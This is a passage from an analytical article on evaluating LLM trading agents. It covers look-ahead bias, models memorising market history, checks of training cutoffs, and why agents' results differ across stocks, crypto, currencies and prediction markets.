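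- Don't keep recomputing a p-value as data arrive and stop when it looks good. One of theirs went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and back to 0.028.
- Include open positions. If a change to the agent makes it hold losing trades longer, a count of closed trades will show an improvement.
- Measure the luck of the schedule. Identical set-ups that ran 15 minutes apart ended with results such as -$88 and +$21.
- Include the situations in which the agent chose not to trade. Doing so gave them 104,780 hours of market data to study instead of 916 positions.

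### What these comparisons miss

An agent with a 90% win rate can still lose money, for example if it gains 1% on each of nine trades and loses 12% on the tenth. In the crypto-futures fleet, liquidations were 3.2% of the closed positions but caused 74% of the gross losses. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *LiveOption*, where eight models traded options around company earnings announcements. GPT-5.6 Terra's median result was a loss of 0.68%, but a few large wins raised its average to a gain of 0.40%, though the interval for that average included zero. Evaluators should therefore report the average and the median next to the win rate.

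A control matched on sector can't detect skill in choosing sectors. An agent that moved into energy stocks before an oil shock would score 50 if it picked ordinary energy companies. In rta-bench-1, the agents' portfolios ranked seven points higher against stocks from any sector than against stocks from the same one, so their choice of sectors may have helped a little. Running the control both with and without sector matching takes almost no extra work.

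Swapping stocks also can't test the agent's choice of how much to invest, because the random versions invest the same amounts. Testing that requires a separate control. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that adjusted its cash to its view of the economy with a version that kept a fixed share in cash. The two earned about the same.

A random agent can be a poor control if it trades much less than the real one. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent using GPT-4.1 nano lost 2.77% on contracts about future events, while a random agent lost 0.13%. But the model traded 2,077 contracts and the random agent traded 83. Per contract, the random agent lost more, 6.2 cents compared with the model's 5.3. The random-choice control avoids this by keeping the agent's trades and changing only what it picked.

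How well an agent compares with human traders depends on which traders are chosen. Barton and colleagues chose theirs from the exchange's leaderboard, keeping those with $1,000 to $100,000 in their accounts. Traders who had lost most of their money were less likely to be in that range, so the typical customer probably does worse than the 50% win rate suggests. The professional managers studied by Akepanidtaworn and colleagues were even more select, since they beat their reference portfolios by 2.6% a year on average. An agent that does worse than either group may still trade as well as the person who would otherwise manage the account.

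## Knowledge of the future that looks like skill

An agent that knew the future would get excellent scores on a factor regression, a holdings attribution and a random-choice control. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) planted such an oracle among a set of trading strategies. The oracle had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed a correction for the number of strategies tried. A statistical test can show that a record is too good to be luck without showing that the agent could have earned it with the information available at the time.

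Knowledge of the future can enter a backtest in two ways. The harness may give the agent information from after the decision, which is a bug that its builder can find and fix. Or the model may have memorized the period from its training data, which even a flawless harness can't prevent.

### Headlines that arrive too early

Suppose the 16:05 headline from the earlier example reports good earnings, and the company's stock closes at $100 that day and opens at $104 the next morning. A backtest that joins news to prices by calendar date buys at $100 and records a 4% gain. A backtest that joins them by publication time can buy no earlier than the next open, at $104, after the jump.

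Wang measured the difference with a simple rule on the 2026 data. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline says the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut.

| Average gain per trade | Joined by calendar date, traded close to close | Joined by publication time, traded from the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 bp (444 trades) | -6.7 bp (458 trades) |
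| The 178 headlines published after the close | +103.0 bp | -8.3 bp |

The after-close headlines account for more than the whole profit. If each of these headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the calendar-date version lost about 15.5 basis points each.

The error inflates results more for some kinds of news than for others. Of the headlines with new earnings facts, 39% came out after the close, compared with only 1% of analysts' rating changes. Matching headlines to returns by calendar date made bad earnings news seem to predict a next-day fall of 0.79% relative to SPY. Matching by publication time reduced the figure to 0.08%. A backtest with this error will therefore tend to make a model look skilled at reading earnings reports.

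The inflated profit requires the early price as well as the early headline. Wang also let GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash see every headline published before midnight, but still filled their orders at the next open. Their returns were 1.4 points lower than with correct timing (interval for the difference: -4.4 to +1.9), so the extra headlines gave them no measurable advantage.

Late information can also come from revised financial statements and from notes that an agent's memory module wrote after the trade in question (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*). FutureSearch, a company that tests AI forecasters, warns that web searches leak later information even with a date filter, because publishers update old articles and later events can affect which results appear.

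Overlap between training and validation outcomes is easier to miss. In the futures test described by EconoTimes, each score covered the next 20 days, so a validation day next to a training day shared most of its outcome with that day. With the days in chronological order, the median validation score over 115 runs was within 0.009 of the private-test score.

### Replaying the agent on a random future

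Wang's look-ahead check searches for such leaks without calling the model again:

1. Choose a cut day.
2. Copy the market data and replace every price and headline after the cut with random ones.
3. Run the model's recorded replies through the harness again, rebuilding every prompt from the altered data.
4. Compare each prompt up to the cut with the original, byte by byte. Any difference means that something from after the cut had reached the agent.

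The check can miss a leak if the cut falls between decision days. Suppose an agent decides on days 45 and 50, and a bug shows it the next day's return. If the cut is on day 50, the return of day 51 is random, so the prompt of day 50 changes and the check finds the bug. If the cut is on day 48, the last prompt to compare is from day 45. That prompt leaks only the return of day 46, which is the same in both copies, so the check passes.

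The package originally made three cuts, at 30%, 55% and 80% of each period. For an agent that decides every fifth day, each cut has about a one-in-five chance of landing on a decision day. The chance that all three miss is therefore about half (0.8³ = 51%), and in 2026 all three did.

To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs, 48 leaks in all: a calendar-date join, the next day's return, headline times set four hours early, and some headlines dated three days early. With the original cuts, the check caught 36 and missed the three one-day leaks in each of the four runs from 2026. With each cut moved to the nearest decision day, it caught all 48 and raised no false alarms on the unaltered harness.

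The check covers only what enters through the prompt. It misses a stock list chosen with hindsight, because the list is the same in every copy, and it also misses any knowledge of the future stored in the model's weights.

### What models remember

In July 2020 a headline reported that Kodak's stock had tripled on a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. A language model rated this good news for the stock with a confidence of 1.0, and the stock rose 318% the next day. In this example from *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the model may have reasoned that the loan would help Kodak, or it may have recalled the surge, which the press covered widely.

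Wang tested recall by giving GPT-5.6 Luna no news or other data and asking how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows of 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the interval around it included zero.

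Larger models tend to remember more. On the same 2022 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.24 and the small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.06.

Other tests had similar results. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4o gave the S&P 500's closing level to within 1% for dates inside its training window, and did much worse for later dates. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 roughly 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how stocks had reacted to events.

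Asking a model what it knows does not reliably reveal what it remembers. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a multiple-choice test of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For share prices and economic figures, they counted only facts that a model could not get right by repeating last month's value. The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months, so for its decisions they took an equally weighted average of the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged rates. Random guessing would then score about 27%.

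GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know the answers to only 38%. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the exact figure, $55.51, as a guess. Filtering out the facts that a model claims to know therefore works poorly. Among the facts that GPT-5 claimed not to know, it got 75% right inside its knowledge window, compared with 33% after the window ended.

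### How memory affects trading

Wang's agents seem to have remembered information about 2022 but not used it in their trades. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for the next 20 days were slightly worse when the data included company names than when the same data omitted them.

The agents invested more when they were given real names. In 43 pairs of runs with the same model, period and seed, the runs with real names had a beta 0.21 higher on average, and a higher beta in 38 of the pairs. Their average return was 1.3 points higher, but the number of significant alphas was no higher.

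Whether the extra exposure looks like skill depends on the year. Ignoring interest on cash, an extra 0.21 of beta adds about 2.5 percentage points to the return when SPY gains 12.1%, as in Wang's 2026 period, and subtracts about 4 when SPY loses 18.6%, as in 2022. An evaluator who tested named agents only in 2026 could mistake the extra exposure for better judgement, or for proof that the models had memorised the winners.

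*From Knowing to Doing*, the study of Chinese stocks behind the KTD-Fin benchmark, suggests why names have this effect. Its agents see only prices and trading volumes. With real tickers, the model Step-3.5-Flash justified buying one stock by calling it a "defensive blue-chip", which appeared nowhere in its data. With the same numbers but hidden tickers, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. A familiar name apparently makes a model more willing to buy. Median returns hardly differed between the two conditions (-2.1% and -1.8%) when the model could use its research tools.

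Memory could still matter more for timing than for picking stocks, which was the worry about JPMorgan's backtest. Wang's 2020 results show little sign of this. The crash is easy to recognise even without dates, yet the blind agents sold near the low.

### Telling the model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model something like "assume that today is 31 May 2023". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models on 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so a lower score is better.

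The models did much better on questions whose answers might have been in their training data. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of that advantage. The remaining advantage was larger for models trained to reason at length, although their written reasoning almost never mentioned later events.

Qian and colleagues found the same with facts. Declaring a date changed how GPT-5 labelled its answers but hardly changed the answers. The share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

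### Hiding names and dates

KTD-Fin changes the data instead, at four levels:

| Level | Company tickers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | real | real |
| Stock-blind | hidden | real |
| Date-blind | real | day numbers |
| Blinded | hidden | day numbers |

The two middle levels show whether a model relies more on knowing the companies or knowing the dates. Each hidden stock has an alias that stays the same within a run and changes between runs. When the agent calls a tool, the harness translates the alias into the real ticker, fetches the data and translates the result back, so the agent never sees a real name.

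To test the disguise, the researchers gave ten language models the same data a blinded agent sees and asked them to identify the stock and the date for 200 stock-date pairs. No model's first guess was the right stock more than 3.0% of the time. The best model's five guesses included the right stock 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for five random guesses among 300 stocks, so the disguised data still reveals a little about which stock it is. No model identified both the stock within five guesses and the date to within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of cases.

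Hiding identities is harder when a test includes news. Wang's blind runs mask the names of companies, well-known products and people, and rescale share prices and price targets. Xu and colleagues caution that such changes can alter the task and still leave clues that identify the episode. They add that failing to elicit a memory from a model doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

Shuffling a system's scores among stocks is a popular control, but it cannot separate skill from knowledge of the future. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) hid the identities of stocks and then ran this control. The scores' rank correlation with returns fell from a weak 0.015 to 0.0004. The paper takes this as a sign of a real signal, but shuffling would also remove a signal leaked from the future.

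### Testing only after the cutoff

DeepFund, a live benchmark, avoids the problem by testing each model only on dates after its training cutoff. According to Xu and colleagues, DeepFund's published results cover March and April 2025, with an extension over the second quarter, and leave out trading fees.

This approach depends on knowing when a model's knowledge ends. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 200 multiple-choice questions for each month, about financial facts that had just become public. Accuracy is high for early months, then declines and levels off. The first month at the lower level marks the boundary.

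| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's training data may include some events from up to four months after its stated cutoff, although this estimate is uncertain and the boundary could be as early as March. Wang treats the months from February 2026 as clean when scoring GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol's sister model. If Luna resembles Sol, some of those months may not be clean.

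A developer may also state more than one cutoff date. Anthropic says Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to February 2025 and its training data ends in July 2025. The later date is safer for a backtest.

A model's knowledge can also end long before its stated cutoff. Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. The 2022 bear market may still be unsuitable for testing that model, because the questions ask for exact monthly figures. A model that can't reproduce those may still have learned that 2022 was a bad year for shares, which is enough to keep an agent in cash.

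The clean period is always short. Four recent models have a measured boundary of June 2026, so by early December a fair comparison between them could use about five months of data. An evaluator who wants to test the agents in a crash has to wait for one or use a past crash that may be in the models' training data.

### Lost memory or a changed market

The obvious way to measure the effect of memory is to compare an agent's results before and after its model's training cutoff. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023. They tested the agents on April to September 2021, when the market gained 13.8%, and on July to December 2024, when it gained 13.4%. The agents' returns were between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem) lower in the second period. The researchers conclude that the agents were relying on memorized history.

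Matching the market's gain removes one difference between the windows, but others remain, such as which stocks led the rise and how steady it was. An agent that favours recent winners would do well in one half-year and badly in another even if it had memorised nothing. Xu and colleagues make the general point that a decline in performance alone cannot identify memorisation, because market conditions change along with the model's exposure to the data.

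Hedge Fund Alpha's *your llms alpha might be mere memorization* describes Look-Ahead-Bench, a 2026 benchmark in which alpha also fades after the cutoff. But the benchmark uses the same two half-years as the first study, so it does not rule out that 2021 suited these agents better than 2024.

*Profit Mirage* also found that 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same when researchers changed the news, prices or indicators. Memory would explain this, but so would a tendency to recommend buying whatever the data show, which language models often have.

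The samples are also too small to measure the drop well. In Wang's runs, alpha has a standard error of 7.2% over a year of data, and so about 12.5% over four clean months. The difference in alpha between a remembered year and those four months has a standard error of 14.4%. Memory would have to add about 29 percentage points of alpha a year for the drop to reach a t-statistic of 2.

In a typical case, *MemTrial* (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini divide money among asset classes over 71 months. Nearly every version of the agent beat an equal split before the model's knowledge cutoff in June 2024, and every version did worse than an equal split afterward. For the basic version, the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

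Market conditions can also hide leakage. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) found that its trading signals earned more after the models' cutoffs than over the full sample, and took this as compelling evidence against leakage. But a favourable market could have offset any returns lost when the models could no longer rely on memory, just as an unfavourable market could cause a drop that looks like such a loss.

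Steady performance across a model's training cutoff also does not prove that nothing leaked. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) wrote two kinds of questions from the same mathematics and physics papers. When models had to fill in words missing from an abstract, most did worse after their cutoffs. On reasoning questions that another model had written from the papers, they did no worse after their cutoffs, and on average slightly better.

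### Comparing models on the same dates

The usual reply to the objection is to compare different models on questions from the same period. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* uses questions that Metaculus resolved in the last quarter of 2024. Their answers could be in the training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not in that of GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better). On later questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21). Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain DeepSeek's lead on the first set. Some of that lead may come from more recent background knowledge rather than from memorised answers.

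*FinCutBench* applies the same idea to finance, using an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the control. In one test, models forecast companies' quarterly earnings from data available before the quarter began. In another, they had to recall the reported earnings without any data. The table compares results for earnings disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, with forecast error in basis points of the share price.

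| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Forecast error before | Forecast error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 31% | 13.8 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 25% | 14.2 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40% | 30% | 16.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% | 14% | 16.1 | 31.0 |

The forecast errors roughly doubled in the later quarters, but the control model's errors rose by about as much on the same questions, so those quarters were harder to forecast. The doubling is therefore not strong evidence that the earlier forecasts came from memory. Relative to the control, Sol and Luna lost recall, but their forecasts did not get measurably worse.

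Memory seems to have mattered more when the models ranked 30 US stocks and funds by expected return. Relative to the control, the rank correlation between their rankings and actual returns fell by 0.33 on average (p = 0.005). In China it fell by 0.05 (p = 0.25). Three of the four models had only three months of data after the boundary. The method also assumes that old and new models react alike to a changing market. If only the new ones favour recent winners, three bad months for winners would produce the same drop.

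*The Information Content of News Embeddings* makes a similar comparison between two models over a longer period. Until about 2021, the larger model, Llama-2, predicted stock returns from news better than the older RoBERTa. Its advantage came mainly from company information already present in earlier news. The advantage then largely disappeared and did not return after Llama-2's training data ended in September 2022. The study's calibration shows that memory could produce this pattern, though the decline began more than a year before the cutoff.

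*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), also by Gao, Jiang and Yan, compares companies instead of models. It scores how likely the model is to have learned each company's outcome for each quarter in training, then tests whether the model's forecasts of capital spending are more accurate where that score is higher. The forecasts were more accurate at higher scores before the training cutoff. The link was no longer significant after the cutoff, but the scores hardly vary in that period, so a link would be hard to detect. The forecasts still predicted spending after the cutoff, so part of their accuracy did not come from knowledge of the outcomes.

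The most direct comparison uses versions of one model trained up to different dates. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained such versions and used them to score news for a stock portfolio. The instruction-following DatedGPT model had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when its training data ended before the test and 3.65 when it had later data. For two other models, the ratio rose from 3.37 to 3.52 and from 0.86 to 1.46. On these figures, memory inflated the results, though for two of the three models by much less than *Profit Mirage* suggests.

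Models trained only on data up to a fixed date would solve the evaluator's problem if they were good enough to trade. Qian and colleagues tested three families of such models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. The models scored close to chance on financial facts both before and after their cutoffs, so their results are weak evidence about the far larger models that people use as trading agents. Training a large model once for every test year would be expensive. *TradingMoE* (2026) instead reruns its 2025 crypto test with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model released in September 2024. Its result differed only modestly from that of a model released in 2026, although the difference combines any effect of the newer model's memory with any improvement in ability.

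## Why an agent does well in one market and badly in another

Live tests avoid the memory problem. Several in 2025 and 2026 had the same models trade in more than one kind of market, and some included prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A model that won in one market often lost in another. It may have understood the first market better, but an agent that behaves the same way everywhere will also get uneven results if its markets move in different directions.

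### The same 21 models on stocks and on Polymarket

Yu and colleagues ran 21 models in LiveTradeBench for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. In one test, each agent divided a simulated account between cash and 15 large US stocks. In the other, it divided an account among the Yes and No sides of ten contracts on the exchange Polymarket, such as "U.S. recession in 2025?" and "Tether insolvent in 2025?". Both tests used the same dates and the same agent design, and neither included trading costs. The table shows seven of the models, with returns in percent.

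| Model | US stocks | Rank | Polymarket | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +6.3 | 1 | -33.7 | 15 |
| GPT-o3 | +6.0 | 2 | -54.8 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.2 | 4 | +1.6 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | +4.3 | 7 | +7.4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +3.6 | 10 | +20.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +2.5 | 16 | -4.7 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | +1.8 | 21 | -57.6 | 21 |
| Average of all 21 | +3.6 | | -22.1 | |

All 21 models made money on stocks, but only four did on Polymarket. The rank correlation between the two sets of returns is 0.17, less than one standard error from zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that trading performance in one market does not generalise to another.

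The returns also had no significant correlation with scores from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The rank correlation was 0.054 for stocks and -0.38 for Polymarket, and with 21 models it would have to be beyond about 0.43 in either direction to be significant. The negative Polymarket figure therefore doesn't establish that better chatbots trade worse.

The lack of a link between the two markets is also weak evidence, because both rankings are mostly noise. On stocks, the average difference between any two of the 21 models was about 1.5 points. Wang's repeated runs of a single model differed by 5.2 points over roughly a year, which scales to about 2.4 points over 50 days. On Polymarket, the median account had a volatility of 65% a year, or 29% over 50 days, while the 21 models' returns had a standard deviation of only 22 points. Even if trading ability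 carried over perfectly between markets, two rankings this noisy would probably show little correlation.

On Polymarket, risk-taking separates the profitable agents from the losing ones better than anything else in the results. All four profitable agents were among the five with the lowest volatility, and all nine agents with annualized volatility above 90% lost at least 13%.

### Long and short positions in Agent Market Arena

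In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) also varied the framework, the software that turns a model into an agent. Their benchmark, Agent Market Arena, combined four frameworks with five models and had each combination trade Tesla, the drug maker BioMarin, bitcoin and ether in August and September 2025. InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory. TradeAgent and HedgeFundAgent are teams whose members play roles in a trading firm, and DeepFundAgent updates its positions from a record of earlier ones. Once a day, each agent chose to buy, sell or hold each asset, with "sell" meaning a bet that the price would fall. The table gives each framework's percentage return when its five models voted on the decision.

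| | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | +46.9 | -6.9 | +0.7 | +18.6 |
| InvestorAgent | +29.1 | -5.5 | -2.2 | -2.0 |
| TradeAgent | -0.4 | +1.2 | -7.3 | -9.9 |
| HedgeFundAgent | -29.2 | +23.7 | -9.1 | +39.7 |
| DeepFundAgent | +8.6 | +9.5 | -0.5 | +4.9 |

In tests by Qian and colleagues, 16 of the 20 combinations of framework and model beat buy and hold on BioMarin, the one asset that fell, but only five did on ether, two on bitcoin and none on Tesla. They conclude that the agents consistently beat buy and hold, but their results support this only for BioMarin. An agent that spends much of its time out of the market, or betting against it, will look good on a falling stock.

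The scoring strengthens this effect. Under the published formula, a "hold" earns nothing that day, even though the instructions describe it as keeping the current position. An agent that bought Tesla on the first day and then held for two months would have missed almost all of the 47% gain.

The benchmark's best-known finding is that the framework matters more than the model. Averaged over the four assets, the gap between the best and worst framework for a given model was 38 points, compared with 17 between the best and worst model in a given framework. But HedgeFundAgent's results are identical for all five models, to two decimal places on every measure and asset. Qian and colleagues credit its hierarchy of sub-agents for this stability. A simpler explanation is that the model had no influence on the trades. On Tesla, the agent lost about as much as a permanent bet against the stock, which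 lost roughly a third.

Without HedgeFundAgent, the average gap is 21 points between frameworks and 22 between models. Frameworks may still matter slightly more, since the gap between best and worst tends to be larger among five models than among three frameworks. But frameworks seemed to matter more than models mostly because HedgeFundAgent took large positions regardless of the model.

### Three markets in AI-Trader

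In *AI-Trader*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models in three live markets: the Nasdaq 100 stocks, the 50 stocks in Shanghai's SSE 50 index, and ten cryptocurrencies. The stock tests ran from 1 October to 7 November 2025, and the crypto test from 1 to 14 November. Returns are in percent.

| | US stocks | Chinese stocks | Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | +9.6 | +1.3 | -14.8 |
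| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +8.4 | -1.2 | -12.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.1 | +0.8 | -15.3 |
| GPT-5 | +1.6 | -3.5 | -16.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.4 | -3.9 | -16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | -0.1 | -1.5 | -18.6 |
| Average of the six | +3.8 | -1.3 | -15.7 |
| Market index | +1.9 | +1.7 | -14.3 |

On average, the agents earned 19.5 percentage points more on US stocks than on crypto. The two indexes' returns differed by 16.2 points, so market movements would account for more than four fifths of the gap in an account that stayed fully invested. The remaining 3.4 points could come from the kind of asset, the dates or the trading frequency (hourly for US stocks, daily for crypto), and a test that changes all three together can't separate their effects. If coins had risen by 14% during the two weeks of the crypto test instead of falling, the same agents could easily have seemed better at trading crypto than stocks.

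Fan and colleagues suggest that agents beat the index more easily in the US because its market is liquid and less driven by policy. They tested only one five-week period per country, so this explanation is a guess. They also credit DeepSeek, the only model to beat the crypto index, with good cash management and well-timed buying after falls. Its cash share peaked at 41%, but holding a constant 15% in cash and the rest in the index would have produced the same return as DeepSeek's.

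### One position in three markets

Suppose agent P has no skill and always keeps 50% of its account invested in whatever market it trades. Over the same three months, a stock market returns +12%, a crypto market -30% and a currency market 0%. The agent returns +6%, -15% and 0%, so its owner may think it is good at trading stocks and bad at trading crypto. Agent Q keeps only 20% invested and loses three percentage points to poor picks in every market.

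| Market | Market return | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | +12% | +6.0% | -0.6% |
| Crypto | -30% | -15.0% | -9.0% |
| Currencies | 0% | 0.0% | -3.0% |
| Return after subtracting exposure × market | | 0% in each | -3% in each |

Agent Q beats agent P by six points in crypto, although Q is three points worse in every market once the evaluator accounts for exposure. Neither agent's skill changes between markets.

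The same trading behaviour also produces larger gains and losses in a more volatile market. During the two months of Agent Market Arena, BioMarin's annualised volatility was 29% and ether's was 72%, so equally good or bad calls would have gained or lost about 2.5 times as much on ether. Leverage multiplies gains and losses further, as it did for the crypto contracts in Alpha Arena. When a leaderboard averages an agent's returns over several markets, the ranking depends mostly on the most volatile one. In LiveTradeBench, the spread between models was 17 times as wide on Polymarket as on stocks.

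Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing information ratios instead of returns, which puts calm and volatile markets on the same scale.

### Markets with no general rise

Shareholders as a group own companies that earn profits, so a stock index tends to rise over the years, and an agent can earn money just by holding it. Currencies offer no comparable return, because when the euro rises against the dollar, one side of the trade gains what the other loses. The same is true of event contracts. One trader holds Yes, another holds No, and the two sides together always pay out $1, so traders as a group lose whatever they pay in costs.

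The Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Lab at the University of Hong Kong ran a live currency test called Agentic Trader. Results ranged from +9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen to -15.1% for DeepSeek, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Neither more trading nor more risk reliably led to better returns. Without a general market rise to increase every account's returns, one would expect this mix of gains and losses from agents without skill.

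A currency agent can still have exposures that look like skill. If it always bets against the dollar, it will profit whenever the dollar weakens. Some agents may also borrow in currencies with low interest rates and hold those with high ones, a strategy known as the carry trade. The carry trade earns a steady income until the high-interest currency suddenly drops. A regression for a currency agent therefore needs factors for the dollar and the carry trade instead of one for the stock market.

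In event contracts, the closest equivalent of beta is a habit of buying one side. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 10% chance of happening, and the prices are right, so that a No costs 90 cents. An agent that buys one No on each contract has an expected profit of zero, but its results will vary:

- With a probability of 35%, none of the events happens. The agent wins every bet and earns 11%.
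- With a probability of 39%, exactly one happens and the agent breaks even.
- With a probability of 26%, two or more happen and the agent loses at least 11%.

Over a third of such agents would finish with a perfect record without making a forecast. When events are related, the bad outcomes cluster. LiveTradeBench had one contract on whether Tether, the company behind the digital dollar USDT, would become insolvent and another on whether USDT would lose its peg to the dollar. A single crisis would probably cause losses on the No side of both, much as a crash hurts most stocks.

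An evaluator can measure an agent's habit of betting No by using an "always No" portfolio as the market factor. This portfolio holds the No side of every contract the agent could have traded. The regression slope then shows how much of the agent's gains came from unusual events not happening. Another sensible reference portfolio always buys the favourite, which is whichever side costs more than 50 cents.

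Agents sometimes prefer Yes to No. In LiveTradeBench's contract on whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a ceasefire in 2025, most agents suddenly switched from No to Yes on 13 October after two hopeful headlines. The price hardly moved, and they gained nothing. On 17 October, when Ukraine's president visited the White House, most of them added to their Yes positions, and the price rose over the next day. They reacted to the news in the same way both times, so their profit the second time is weak evidence of good judgement.

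A contract's price determines how risky it is. If a Yes costs 10 cents and the price is right, the buyer either loses everything or makes nine times the stake, with a standard deviation of 300% of the stake. At 90 cents, the standard deviation is 33%. An agent that favours unlikely outcomes therefore takes far more risk per dollar than one that favours likely ones, even when neither borrows money.

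Some prices that look wrong offer no real profit. A No contract bought at 97 cents on an event that almost certainly won't happen earns 3.1% at settlement. If settlement is a year away and T-bills pay 4%, the agent would earn more from T-bills, at least on an exchange that pays no interest on the stake.

### Trading costs and the speed of news

In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each traded event contracts with $10,000 of real money. On the US exchange Kalshi, they chose from a fixed list of 29 contract series and lost between 16.0% and 30.8% from 12 January to 9 March 2026. From 9 February, the same models also traded on Polymarket with separate accounts. They could search the whole exchange for contracts there, and they lost only 1.1% on average.

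Zhang and colleagues report an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% for the four weeks when both tests were running. Their other figures suggest a smaller loss of 12%, with the average Kalshi account falling from about $8,620 on 14 February to $7,605 on 9 March. That is still far worse than the result on Polymarket.

The researchers could not tell whether the models chose better contracts on Polymarket or found more favourable prices there. The models also traded less on Polymarket, together making about 17 trades a day compared with 51 on Kalshi, and one model made none. An agent that trades less pays the bid-ask spread less often. The spread is the difference between the buying and selling prices, often 2 to 5 cents on these exchanges. An agent that buys at 50 cents when it can sell only at 48 immediately loses 4% of its stake.

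Win rates were a poor guide to profit here too. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85% overall, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost only 0.09%. A contract that costs 10 cents has to win only one time in ten to break even.

Fees depend on the price of the contract. In *PredictionMarketBench*, which replays Kalshi's records, an agent that accepts an existing offer pays 7% × price × (1 - price) per contract. At 50 cents, the fee is 1.75 cents, or 3.5% of the stake. At 10 cents it is 6.3% of the stake, and at 90 cents it is 0.7%. An agent that leaves an order waiting for someone else to accept pays a quarter as much.

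The benchmark covers four events from January 2026, each with $1,000 to trade over 37 to 67 hours. The agent using GPT-4.1 nano lost 6.5% on contracts about bitcoin's price, 3.4% on college football and 1.9% on a professional game, but gained 0.7% on New York's temperature. A simple rule gained 6.4% on the bitcoin contracts by buying after unusual price drops and selling after unusual rises, mostly with orders that waited at a set price. Four events are too few to show that the model understands weather better than sport.

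*ALPHAOPSBENCH* (2026) shows how much assumptions about trading costs matter. It had Qwen3.8-27B turn written ideas into trading programs, then replayed them on Polymarket data from June to September 2026. In a simulator that followed the recorded orders in detail, about 26% of the programs' orders filled and the average return was -3.5%. In a simpler simulator based on past trades, over 95% of orders filled and the average return was +0.8%. The two simulators handled different sets of programs and contracts, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure execution costs. A cleaner test added a 2% fee to the same trades in the simpler simulator, which turned an average gain of 0.63% into a loss of 0.20%.

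The value of reading news depends on how fast the price reacts. If traders move a contract from 40 to 55 cents within a minute of an announcement, an agent that runs every 15 to 45 minutes, like those in *Prediction Arena*, buys at 55. Yu and colleagues' delay test gives a rough comparison between markets. On stocks, using the agents' decisions from two days earlier raised the average return by only 0.03 points. On Polymarket, delays lowered returns by up to about two points. Fresh information apparently helped on Polymarket, but far too little to offset the agents' losses there.

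Prices probably react slowest in contracts that few people watch. These contracts also tend to have the widest spreads and the fewest offers, so a trader may need a much larger edge to profit from them.

### Accurate forecasts that earn nothing

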